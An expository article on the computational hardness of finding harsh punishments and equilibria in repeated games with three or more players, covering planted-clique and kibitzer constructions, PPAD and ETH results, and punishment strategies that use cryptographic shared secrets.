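Mixing over very few actions is not always enough to punish a deviator. In a small version of one of Hansen and colleagues' examples, each of two punishers has 10 actions. For every way of picking two actions from each punisher's set, the deviator has an action that gives a payoff of 1 if both punishers stay within that selection and 0 otherwise. Punishers who mix evenly over all 10 actions hold the deviator to an expected payoff of 0.04, but if they use only two actions each, the deviator can always get 1. The easily computed random threats that Andersen and Conitzer proposed, in which each punisher mixes over a small set of actions, therefore don't deter deviation here unless those sets are fairly large.

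### Planted cliques

Trying every pair of lists approximates threat values to a fixed error in quasi-polynomial time. If this approximation were NP-hard, every problem in NP could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which few researchers expect. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012), in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, therefore based their case for intractability on the difficulty of detecting a planted clique.

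A clique is a set of nodes that are all neighbours of each other. In a random graph, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes gets an edge. Someone then either leaves the graph alone or secretly chooses some nodes and adds every missing edge between them. The task is to tell which happened. In a random graph with a million nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 nodes at most, so finding a clique of 100 would reveal that one had been planted. But the best polynomial-time methods that Eickmeyer and colleagues knew of needed a planted clique whose size was on the order of the square root of the number of nodes, or about 1,000 here.

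Searching for small cliques takes quasi-polynomial time, and the planted clique conjecture is that no method is significantly faster. According to *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024), researchers in several areas have relied on this conjecture, for example in a public-key encryption scheme.

Eickmeyer and colleagues turn the graph into a game in which each punisher names a node. One of the deviator's actions pays 1 if the two nodes are not neighbours. Its other actions pay off if a punisher keeps to a small set of nodes. When the graph contains a planted clique, the punishers can spread their choices over it and the deviator gets almost nothing. Without one, the punishers can't spread out and still name neighbours most of the time, so the deviator gets close to 0.382 or more. Any method with an error below half of this, about 0.19, would therefore detect planted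 cliques. (The graphs they use are sparser than in the example above, which makes the gap larger.)

A program that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. Eickmeyer and colleagues left open whether any polynomial-time method can do better. Their result is weaker evidence than NP-hardness because it rests on a conjecture about one problem. But unlike the colouring game, it concerns errors large enough to matter to the players.

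### Exact values, and players with few actions

The threat value can be irrational, in which case agents can't write it exactly as a fraction or finite decimal. In another of Hansen and colleagues' games, each of two punishers chooses between two actions, First and Second. The deviator has one action that pays 1 if both choose First, one that pays 1 if punisher 1 chooses Second, and one that pays 1 if punisher 2 does. If both punishers play First with probability p, the deviator can get the larger of p² and 1 − p. The harshest punishment makes these equal, so p ≈ 0.618 and the threat value is (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, the same irrational number as in the planted-clique result. With two players and fractional payoffs, the threat value is always a fraction.

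Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen (2017) established how hard the exact problem is in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements*. With three or more players, comparing a threat value with a given number is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and may be harder. But this adds little to the earlier results for agents that need only a few decimal places.

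The number of actions the deviator has matters more. If it has only two, and all payoffs are 0 or 1, Hansen and colleagues' method finds the exact threat value in a single pass through the table. That value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 (it was 3/4 in the H/T game). If the deviator has k actions, each punisher needs no more than k of its own, so a program can try every selection of k actions for each punisher and solve the resulting small games. When the punishers have 100 actions each, there are about 24.5 million small games if the deviator has two actions and about 3 × 10²⁶ if it has 10. Hansen and colleagues give evidence that no method can avoid this kind of growth, because a much faster method could also be used to find cliques of a given size much faster.

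The threat value is also easier to approximate when one of the two punishers has few actions. If punisher 1 has only two, a program can try 101 evenly spaced probabilities of playing the first and solve a linear programme for punisher 2 each time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best result is within 0.005 of the threat value. So the difficult three-player games are those in which every player has many actions.

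### Clogged networks and symmetric games

Structure in a game does not always make threats easier to compute. In a congestion game, players choose routes through a network, and the delay on each link depends on how many of them use it. The others can punish a player by clogging its routes. Borgs and colleagues proved that computing the longest delay they can force on that player is NP-complete, even in networks without loops.

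The proof uses links that cause no delay for a single user but delay everyone by 1 when two or more share them. Each punisher stands for a variable in a logical formula, and its choice of route makes the variable true or false. Certain links stand for the formula's clauses, and the deviator has to cross one of them. If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, the punishers can occupy all of these links, and the deviator is always delayed. If no assignment does, at least one of these links is free whatever the punishers do, so a deviator that chooses among them at random will sometimes avoid the delay.

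A secret coin would not help these punishers, since every combination of routes leaves a gap. Their difficulty is the number of combinations, which is about 10¹⁵ for fifty punishers with two routes each. The linear programme used to find correlated punishments in smaller games would then be too large to write down. Agents that share a network may therefore struggle to work out how to exclude a cheater from it, even if they can coordinate perfectly.

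In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and swapping the players just swaps their payoffs. Many textbook examples of repeated games are symmetric, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Borgs and colleagues showed that threat values are still NP-hard to compute in symmetric games with three players. They adapted the colouring game so that every player can either name a coloured node or guess another player's node, and set the payoffs so that the two punishers do best to name nodes and the punished player does best to guess. The proof works only if the number of actions can grow. If it is fixed, a symmetric game is a special case of an anonymous game, for which a polynomial-time approximation exists.

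### Does the punishment have to be the harshest?

Borgs and colleagues themselves call the NP-hardness of threat values "no real obstacle" to using the folk theorem, because players can use it without knowing their exact threat values. Suppose the best punishment the agents can find holds a deviator to w a round, which is somewhat more than its threat value θ. If M is the most it can get in one round, a plan that gives it v a round is safe when

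γ ≥ (M − v)/(M − w).

This is the earlier condition with w in place of θ. A milder punishment requires more patience, and it rules out plans that give the deviator less than w.

In the colouring game, the loss can be very small. Suppose a graph with 100 nodes is 3-colourable, but the punishers only manage to colour 90 of the nodes without a clash. They can ignore the other 10 and hold player 3 to 1/90, or about 0.011, instead of 0.01. For a plan that gives player 3 a steady 0.5 a round, the required discount factor rises from 0.5051 to 0.5056. The only plans that become impossible to enforce are those that would give player 3 between 0.01 and 0.011, and few agreements are likely to depend on such a small margin.

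Agents can also check how harsh a given punishment is, because the deviator's best reply in a round is easy to compute, but they can't easily check whether a harsher one exists. The hardness of computing threat values therefore leads them to pass up agreements they could have enforced, particularly those that leave some player with little more than its threat value, though they can still avoid relying on a punishment that is too weak. If agents aim for plans that treat everyone reasonably well, they may never notice this limitation.

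The planted-clique games are harder to dismiss. A plan that gives the deviator 0.2 a round is enforceable if the players are patient enough, because the punishers could hold the deviator close to 0 if they knew where the clique was. But if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can be relied on to find a punishment that holds the deviator much below 0.38. The punishers would then be unable to enforce a wide range of agreements, including some that are not especially unfair. However, these games are built by hiding a clique in a random graph, and there is no obvious reason why a market or a shared network would contain anything similar.

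Some experiments suggest that good punishments are easier to find in more natural games. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice and colleagues tested several programs on three kinds of team game: agents who must meet while avoiding a pursuer, robots crossing a grid in hostile wind, and sensors transmitting on radio channels that an opponent jams. An exact solver that treated the whole game as one formula failed to finish within ten minutes even on small games. A program that used a standard local optimiser, which can get stuck on a mediocre answer, finished even the largest games in that time. Its results were very close to the exact values, but exact methods only worked on small games, so this is little evidence of its accuracy on large ones. The optimiser can underestimate what a team can achieve but does not overestimate it, so agents who use it to plan a threat will not count on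 a harsher punishment than they can deliver.

As noted earlier, an approximate punishment is not enough in zero-sum games. Borgs and colleagues used such a game to prove that finding even one equilibrium is hard with three or more players. Their game includes an extra player, called the kibitzer, who profits from the others' mistakes.

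## Finding any equilibrium at all with three or more players

Borgs and colleagues proved that with three or more players, finding any equilibrium of a repeated game is PPAD-hard, even if the agents accept a small error. The problem therefore remains hard for agents that settle for a threat milder than the harshest punishment, or that play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round and never threaten anyone. With two players, finding an equilibrium of a repeated game takes polynomial time.

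### The kibitzer game

The proof starts from an arbitrary one-shot game and adds one player, the kibitzer, named after an onlooker who tells card players what they should have done. The original players choose their actions, and at the same time the kibitzer names one of those players and an action available to that player. If the named action would have earned the player more in the original game than its actual choice, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. These payments are the only payoffs in the new game.

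In symbols, if the original players choose the actions a, and the kibitzer names player j and action b, then

kibitzer's payoff = uⱼ(b, a₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(a),

where uⱼ is player j's payoff in the original game and a₋ⱼ stands for the other original players' actions. Player j gets the same amount with the opposite sign.

In the earlier game, A and B receive 6 and 2 at Up–Left, 0 and 5 at Up–Right, 0 and 0 at Down–Left, and 3 and 1 at Down–Right. The kibitzer's payoffs are as follows.

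| A and B play | Kibitzer names A, Up | A, Down | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up–Left | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Up–Right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Down–Left | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Down–Right | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The kibitzer can name something profitable in every row except the last, Down–Right, which is also the only Nash equilibrium when A and B play once. The two coincide because the kibitzer's highest expected payoff is the largest gain that any one of the original players could make by switching actions. That gain is zero exactly when the original players are at a Nash equilibrium, whether or not they randomise.

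### Why repetition does not help

Suppose the players repeat the kibitzer game forever. An original player can always avoid an expected loss by playing a best reply, in the original game, to the mixes of the other original players. The kibitzer can also avoid an expected loss by naming player 1 and an action drawn at random from player 1's own mix, which makes the expected payment zero. So in equilibrium nobody's expected payoff is below 0, and because the payments sum to zero, everyone's must be exactly 0. The same reasoning applies from any later round that equilibrium play can reach.

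Suppose the original players reach a round in which their mixes are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The kibitzer can name the best available improvement for a positive expected payoff, then copy player 1's mix in all later rounds. It then expects more than 0 in total from that round on, so the strategies were not an equilibrium. The others can't deter the kibitzer by threatening later punishment, because copying player 1 keeps its expected payoff from falling below 0 whatever they do.

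The original players must therefore play a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round. A program that finds equilibria of repeated games with k + 1 players will also find equilibria of one-shot games with k players. With k = 2, this means that finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is at least as hard as finding one of a two-player one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard. With k = 1, the one-shot problem is only to pick the best action from a list, which is consistent with Littman and Stone's fast algorithm for two-player repeated games. The extra player doesn't make the game much larger. If the two original players have 50 actions each, the kibitzer has 100, and the game has 250,000 outcomes.

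One objection is that these players have nothing to gain by cooperating. A and B could use threats to sustain average payoffs of 4 and 3 in their original game, but in the kibitzer version every player's threat value is 0, and so is every equilibrium payoff. The folk theorem usually concerns payoffs strictly above the threat values. Borgs and colleagues reply that each player could have an extra option to lower everyone else's payoff slightly without lowering its own, which would push the threat values below 0. For their proof to work, the total damage to any player has to stay below half of the error ε that the agents tolerate. This answers the objection formally, but it doesn't show that equilibria are hard to find when a breakdown of cooperation would greatly reduce everyone's payoff. In such games, the random punishments of Andersen and Conitzer may well be enough.

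The kibitzer also has a very different role from the other players, so the proof does not cover symmetric games. Borgs and colleagues conjectured that finding equilibria is just as hard in repeated symmetric games with three or more players, but they could not prove it. They also left open whether agents can efficiently find equilibria of repeated congestion games, where computing the threats is NP-hard.

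### What the agents have to produce

The exact version of the theorem concerns the time-limited programs described earlier, which Borgs and colleagues call strategy machines. A strategy machine turns the history of play into probabilities for the player's next action. It has no private memory, so anyone with the program and the history can work out those probabilities. In round t of a game of size n, it may run for at most (nt)^c steps, where c is a constant. Given a three-player game with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, the task is to produce three strategy machines that form an ε-equilibrium.

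The error ε can be 1 divided by any fixed power of n, and 1 − γ can be as small as 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, with n = 100, the agents might accept an error of 0.01 and have a discount factor of 0.99. If c = 2, each machine may take 25 million steps in round 50. Larger powers give the machines more time but don't make the problem easier in the sense of the theorem.

These time limits apply only to the three machines. A deviator may use any function from histories to actions, even one that no computer could evaluate, and the machines have to be safe against all of them. The kibitzer doesn't need this freedom, because it can find its best move just by running the other players' machines on the history and comparing the 2n things it could name.

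Approximate equilibria need a more careful argument, because a mistake in a single round barely lowers a patient player's average payoff. If we check only the first round, an ε-equilibrium of the three-player repeated game guarantees only a 3ε/(1 − γ)-equilibrium of the two-player game. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is an error of 0.3. Borgs and colleagues instead simulate about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, here 100, with the kibitzer making its most profitable move each time, and check the original players' mixed strategies in every round. These rounds carry about 63% of the weight in the discounted average, so if the kibitzer could gain much in all of them, it could gain more overall than an ε-equilibrium allows. In at least half of all simulations, some round gives an equilibrium with an error of at most 16ε, or 0.016. If a simulation fails, the program runs another.

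The simulation uses random choices, so a fast method for three-player repeated games would give a fast randomised method for every problem in PPAD.

### What this means for learning rules

Suppose an efficient learning rule could play any three-player repeated game and was always a best reply when the other two players used it. Three copies of the rule would then be an equilibrium of every such game, and finding that equilibrium would only require copying the program. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm, no efficient general-purpose learning rule is always a best reply to itself, even approximately, in games with three or more players.

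This applies to no-regret rules, among others, and Borgs and colleagues conclude that it undermines the strategic case for using them. An agent whose opponents all use such a rule may do better with something else. But the result only shows this for some games, which may resemble the kibitzer game. It also doesn't rule out a suitable rule for two players who know the payoff table, since both can run Littman and Stone's algorithm.

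If PPAD ≠ P, however, the exceptions can't be limited to a few games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that every polynomial-time algorithm would then fail to find a close approximation to an equilibrium in infinitely many two-player one-shot games.

### How rough an equilibrium is still hard to find

In the theorem, the error shrinks as the game grows. Agents might be satisfied with a fixed error, such as 0.1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For one-shot games, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee an error of about 0.31 with two players and about 0.5 with three, and that the guaranteed error approaches 1 as the number of players grows. An error of 1 guarantees nothing, because no player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies.

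With two players, a program can find an approximate equilibrium with a smaller fixed error ε in quasi-polynomial time. As with threat values, it tries every mix over a limited number of actions, here proportional to (log N)/ε², where N is the number of actions available. A proof of PPAD-hardness is therefore unlikely, for the same reason as before, and proving that no much faster method exists requires an assumption stronger than PPAD ≠ P.

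In a problem called End-of-Line, the input is a starting point in an enormous network of paths, described by two circuits that compute the next and the previous node. The task is to find an end of a path other than the given start. One must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that every method of solving End-of-Line takes time roughly exponential in the size of the circuits. In 2016, Aviad Rubinstein showed that if PPAD-ETH is true, finding a two-player equilibrium to within some small fixed error takes quasi-polynomial time.

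Deng and colleagues extended this in October 2026 to every fixed error below 1, for games with a sufficiently large but fixed number of players. They turn a small game into a larger one in which each player submits a list of t entries, each a full set of actions for the small game. A filter goes through the lists one entry at a time. It scores each entry by how well its actions do against the mix of all players' current entries, and cuts the weight of lists with low scores until only a fixed fraction of the total weight remains. A player gets 1 if its list keeps its full weight to the end and 0 otherwise.

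After enough rounds, the average payoff must be close to 0. But if the lists never reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game, every round has enough low-scoring entries for the filter to cut, so a player who submits the highest-scoring entries gets almost 1. Therefore, if no player can gain nearly 1 by switching strategies, the players' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game.

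The result matters little in practice when the allowed error is large. Known algorithms guarantee an error of at most 0.99 with up to 100 players, so achieving that error can be hard only in games with at least 101 players. Even if each player has two actions, a 101-player game has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible outcomes, too many for anyone to write out the payoff table.

The kibitzer construction doesn't carry this improvement over to repeated games either. Finding an equilibrium of a k-player one-shot game with error ε this way requires an equilibrium of the repeated game with error ε/(8k). For 101 players and an error of 0.99, that is about 0.0012. When the one-shot game has two players, an error of 0.31 is already easy to achieve, so the construction can't show that three-player repeated games are hard for errors above about 0.02. A fast method might still exist for agents willing to tolerate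 larger errors.

### A conjecture that became a theorem

Some hardness results for equilibria also depended on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns networks of many players who each play separate two-player games with a few neighbours. According to the conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave all but a small fixed fraction of the players close to a best reply. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) raises the worry that the conjecture might be false, which would have left such results without support.

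OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, in a preprint that Deng and colleagues cite. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) says the proof covers the original, stronger form of the conjecture, in which translating a PPAD problem into such a network is allowed to increase the problem's size only slightly. This limit matters for exact running times, because a translation that greatly enlarged the problem would weaken any lower bound derived from it.

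In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) assumed the conjecture and PPAD-ETH to show that the quasi-polynomial search for two-player equilibria is close to the best possible when the error shrinks as the game grows. The exponent in the search's running time is proportional to (log N)/ε², so halving the error quadruples the exponent. The conjecture has since been proved, so the result now depends only on PPAD-ETH.

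### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-ETH is named after an older assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI models refuted in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all assignments takes 2ⁿ steps. A 1985 algorithm described in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reduces this to about 1.618ⁿ, which is still exponential. If ETH were true, some exponential growth would be unavoidable.

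According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October without human input. An OpenAI model found one independently. Both labs also had a computer check a proof in the language Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to a power proportional to

n · log log n / √(log n).

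As n grows, this power becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is what refutes ETH.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. Three switches have to satisfy two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on", and five of the eight possible settings satisfy both. The rules share switch 2, so a program can't count the solutions to each rule separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The program uses this value and the slope of −2 to work back to the original count of 5 at T = 0. Larger puzzles need more values and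 slopes, and the hard part of the proof is limiting the computation needed to find them.

Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumes ETH has now lost its premise. One example is the claim that colouring a graph of n nodes with three colours takes time exponential in n. Another is the second bound in Golowich's paper, on games in which a referee asks two teammates independent random questions and scores their answers.

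Most of these bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed in 1990, instead of ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis is equivalent to assuming that 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. Under this hypothesis, three-colouring still can't be solved in time 2^(n^0.99). Golowich's bound for teammates probably holds too, since the step that uses ETH appears to need only a weaker assumption of this kind.

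The hardness results for threats and equilibria in repeated games do not rely on ETH. The NP-hardness results need only P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms leave open because they are far from polynomial. PPAD-hardness means that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, which requires no assumption about 3-SAT.

PPAD-ETH is closer to the refuted hypothesis. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to End-of-Line, so the problem can be translated into satisfiability and solved with the new algorithms. But these algorithms reduce the exponent only by a factor of about √(log n)/log log n, and Deng and colleagues observe that the original statement of PPAD-ETH already allows for logarithmic factors of this size, so the refutation doesn't directly contradict it. There is still reason for some caution, because ETH had gone unrefuted since 1999 and PPAD-ETH is a similar guess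 about a less familiar problem.

The new algorithms don't help agents running on real computers. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For puzzles with a limited number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima found that the proven running time beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. By comparison, a punisher looking for a three-colouring of a 100-node graph could write the puzzle with 300 variables, one for each combination of node and colour.

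## The view that limits on the cheater restore enforcement: punishment with shared secrets

The proof that equilibria are hard to find assumes that the agents have limited computing power but that a cheater does not. Halpern and colleagues agree that the proof is correct but dispute its conclusion. We want equilibria that agents can find quickly partly because agents have limited computing power, so it seems reasonable to put the same limit on a cheater.

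They therefore change two assumptions. A deviator must run in polynomial time, like everyone else, and the players are stateful machines, programs that keep private memory, such as a secret key, between rounds. A program can then find an ε-equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, if secure public-key encryption exists. Cryptographers generally assume it does, but nobody has proved it.

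Punishment with shared secrets requires both private memory for the punishers and a limit on the deviator's computing power. Without private memory, the punishers know only what is in the public history, so they have no secret to coordinate on. A deviator with unlimited computing power can work out the punishers' secret keys from the public ones.

### From a broken agreement to a shared secret

In the H/T game, the punishers can hold player 3's payoff to 3/4 by randomising independently and to 1/2 by using a secret coin. Suppose the players have agreed on the plan that gives player 3 an average of 0.7, which the punishers can enforce only with the secret coin.

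The strategy has three phases. In the first, everyone follows the plan, a fixed, repeating sequence of moves, until somebody departs from it.

If player 3 does so, the second phase begins, and the punishers create their secret. Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and a matching secret key, which decrypts it. Each punisher generates a pair of keys, stores the secret key and broadcasts the public key through its moves in the game, playing H for 0 and T for 1. Punisher 1 then picks a random string of bits, called a seed, encrypts it with punisher 2's public key and broadcasts the result in the same way. Punisher 2 decrypts the result to recover the seed, which player 3 cannot read despite having seen every move.

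A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest public-key schemes, shows how this works. Punisher 2's public key is 33 and 3. To send the seed 4, punisher 1 computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. In binary this is 011111, so punisher 1 plays H once and then T five times. Punisher 2, whose secret key is 7, recovers the seed by dividing 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Player 3 could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, which makes them much harder to factor, and real schemes also mix random digits into each message.

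In the third phase, the punishers use a pseudorandom function, which takes the seed and the round number and returns bits that look random to anyone who does not know the seed. Both punishers compute it in every round and play H if the first bit is 0 and T if it is 1. To player 3, their choices look like flips of a secret coin, so player 3 gets about 1/2 a round from then on. One short seed is enough for all later rounds, so the punishers never need to exchange keys again. This phase needs no further assumption, since pseudorandom functions exist if public-key encryption does.

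The same method works for any correlated punishment. Linear programming finds the probability of each joint action, and the punishers use the pseudorandom bits to draw one. Players with more than two actions divide their actions into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. If there are more than two punishers, one of them picks the seed and sends each of the others its own encrypted copy.

### What the theorem guarantees

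The main theorem concerns games with a fixed number of players c and whole-number payoffs between fixed limits b and a. For every c, a and b, and every polynomial q, there are a polynomial f and a polynomial-time algorithm F that work for any sequence of games G₁, G₂, … in which Gₙ has at most n actions per player. If 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, is 1 divided by a polynomial in n and is at most 1/f(n), then the programs that F returns form a 1/q-equilibrium of the repeated games.

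Here a 1/q-equilibrium means that for each player, and each polynomial-time program D that the player might switch to, there is a size n₀ such that for all n ≥ n₀,

payoff from D ≤ payoff from following the strategy + 1/q(n).

The same F and f work for every game with the given limits, but n₀ can depend on D. The definition favors the deviator in one respect, because D can contain different built-in hints of limited length for each size of game.

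The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily a cooperative one. F chooses the plan by computing a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, which is a joint lottery over outcomes in which a player who learns only its own part has no reason to play something else. F then turns the lottery into a fixed sequence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so F would return that. But the same argument works for any sequence that gives every player at least its correlated threat value, and a designer could instead use linear programming to find the one with the largest total payoff.

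### Why a successful cheater would break the encryption

A deviator can profit during the third phase only if it can predict the punishers' choices better than chance. To show that it can't, Halpern and colleagues compare the real punishment with two imaginary ones. In the ideal version, the punishers draw their actions from a truly random and perfectly secret source, and the encrypted messages contain only zeros, so the deviator learns nothing useful and gets only its correlated threat value. In the intermediate version, the messages still contain only zeros, but the punishers privately receive a random seed and use the pseudorandom function. In the real version, the messages contain the seed.

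If a deviator earned noticeably more in the intermediate version than in the ideal one, someone could distinguish the pseudorandom function from true randomness by letting the deviator play many times against punishers whose choices come from an unknown source and checking its average winnings. By definition, no polynomial-time program can do this. If the deviator earned noticeably more in the real version than in the intermediate one, a similar test would distinguish an encrypted seed from encrypted zeros and so break the encryption. The deviator's winnings in the real version must therefore be almost the same as in the ideal one.

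The tests are quite practical for a proof. With payoffs between 0 and 1, n = 100 and an expected gain of 0.01, the proof requires a million simulated games. Each simulation can stop after about n/(1 − γ) rounds, because later payoffs carry almost no weight. But a test runs in polynomial time only if the deviator it simulates does, so a deviator with unlimited computing power could win every round without contradicting any cryptographic assumptions.

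### The kibitzer game with correlated punishment

In the kibitzer game, the kibitzer names one of the original players and an action, and collects whatever that player would have gained by using it. Suppose the original players draw their actions a from a joint lottery. If the kibitzer names player j and action b, its expected payoff is

E[uⱼ(b, a₋ⱼ)] − E[uⱼ(a)].

To hold the kibitzer to zero, the players need a lottery for which this is not positive for any j and b. This means that no player would do better by committing to a single action before the draw. Game theorists call such a lottery a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players have to randomise independently, the same condition describes a Nash equilibrium, which is why the problem was PPAD-hard. If they can share a secret, each condition is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. With two original players and 50 actions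 each, they can find a suitable lottery by solving a linear programme with 2,500 probabilities and 100 such conditions.

For example, suppose A and B play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −2 for a tie. Choosing all three actions with equal probability is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player averages −2/3 and the kibitzer gets exactly 0. If A and B share a secret, they can instead randomly pick one of the six outcomes that aren't ties. Each then averages 0, but a player who committed to one action in advance would still average −2/3 because they would sometimes tie. The kibitzer therefore loses 2/3 a round.

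Borgs and colleagues assumed in their proof that this couldn't happen, because the kibitzer could always copy player 1's mix of actions. Copying works when player 2 chooses independently of player 1. When their choices are secretly linked, a kibitzer who copies player 1's mix ties with player 2 a third of the time, while player 1 never does.

The other players can also push A's or B's average payoff below zero. To punish A, B and the kibitzer use their shared secret to pick B's action at random, and the kibitzer names the action that beats it. A then averages −2/3 a round whatever it does, which is 5/3 less than the 1 it would have got from that action.

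This makes a new kind of plan enforceable. For example, A can play Rock and B can play Paper in every round while the kibitzer names A and Rock, so that nobody ever pays anything. Rock against Paper is not a Nash equilibrium, and the kibitzer could collect 2 at once by naming Scissors instead. A could also gain 2 by switching to Scissors. But whichever of them deviated would face losses for the rest of the game, so both will stick to the plan if they are patient enough. The agents no longer have to find a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is still as hard as before.

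### Earlier uses of cryptography, and games on a network

Several researchers had already used cryptography to coordinate players. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed how players could reach a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game without a trusted mediator to draw the lottery and tell each player its part. Urbano and Vila used encryption to coordinate players in a 2002 paper and in a 2004 paper on repeated games.

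Olivier Gossner's work came closest to the three-phase strategy. According to Halpern and colleagues, he showed in 1998 that players with limited computing power can sustain any payoffs above their correlated threat values if they can talk in public. In 2000 he used a similar strategy to obtain the same result without public talk. His results cover three players who do not discount the future, and he did not ask how hard such strategies are to find. He also claimed that the results fail with discounting. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting a small error ε and requiring players to be patient enough for the size of the game.

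The theorem also extends to some graphical games with many players. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. A full payoff table for 100 players would be too large even with two actions each. But if nobody has more than three neighbours, each player needs a table of at most 16 entries, and the whole game fits in 1,600. Only a deviator's neighbours can affect its payoff, so at most three players have to coordinate the punishment, however large the network is. The extension requires a fixed limit on the number of neighbours, so it doesn't cover a congested network in which any user can delay any other.

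### Patience and free rounds

While the punishers exchange keys, nobody is punishing the deviator. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the deviator gets its highest possible payoff M in all m rounds from the deviation to the end of the exchange. It then gets its correlated threat value θ. A plan worth v a round is safe if

γᵐ ≥ (M − v)/(M − θ).

This is the usual condition with γᵐ in place of γ. For the plan that gives player 3 an average of 0.7 in the H/T game, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The necessary patience depends on key length, because each punisher can send only one bit a round. The table compares a secret that the punishers already share with two ways of exchanging one. Elliptic-curve encryption is an older, widely used method. ML-KEM-512 is the smallest version of an encryption standard from NIST, the US standards agency, designed to withstand quantum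 computers.

| How the punishers get their secret | Public key and encrypted seed | Rounds before punishment starts (m) | Lowest safe γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share it in advance | none | 1 | 0.6 |
| Elliptic-curve encryption | 256 + 256 bits | 513 | 0.999 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 6,400 + 6,144 bits | 12,545 | 0.99996 |

At γ = 0.99, which is patient by the standards of most of the examples so far, either exchange takes so long that the punishment deters almost nothing. Punishers with 64 actions each could send six bits a round and shorten the ML-KEM exchange to about 2,100 rounds. The worst case is also too pessimistic for the H/T game, because encrypted bits look much like coin tosses and would hold player 3 to about 3/4 during the exchange.

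These free rounds come from the rule that agents can communicate only through their moves. Many software agents can send each other messages, and they could use these to exchange keys between two rounds or before the game starts, even if the deviator can read the messages. The deviator would then benefit only from the round in which it cheated.

The plan can require even more patience than the key exchange. F has to turn a lottery over all outcomes into a fixed sequence, which may be very long, and an impatient player cares about where in the sequence it is. For three players with 10 actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the proof's lemmas give a sequence of up to 601,000 rounds and require 1 − γ to be below about 1 in 360 million. If the agents played one round a second, they would have to give substantial weight to payoffs 11 years away. This is a worst-case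 bound, and a plan that repeats a few outcomes requires far less patience.

Halpern and colleagues also assume that every player sees every action. The punishers need this to notice a deviation and to read each other's keys. If punisher 2 misread one bit of the encrypted seed, it would probably recover the wrong seed or none. Its choices would then no longer match punisher 1's, and player 3 would again get about 3/4. The punishers could protect their messages with an error-correcting code, but this would add to the free rounds.

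### When one agent can out-compute the others

The theorem describes what happens as games grow, so it gives no guarantee for any single game. In the formal strategy, the seed has as many bits as a player has actions, so in the H/T game it has two bits, and player 3 could try all four seeds. Any sensible designer would use at least 128 bits, whatever the size of the game.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) provide some theory for this in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*. They study a fixed, finite game in which only the length of the encrypted messages grows. They prove that any Nash equilibrium of the original game has a counterpart among polynomial-time players, up to a negligible error. The result doesn't cover infinitely repeated games, but it suggests that the argument needs long keys rather than large games.

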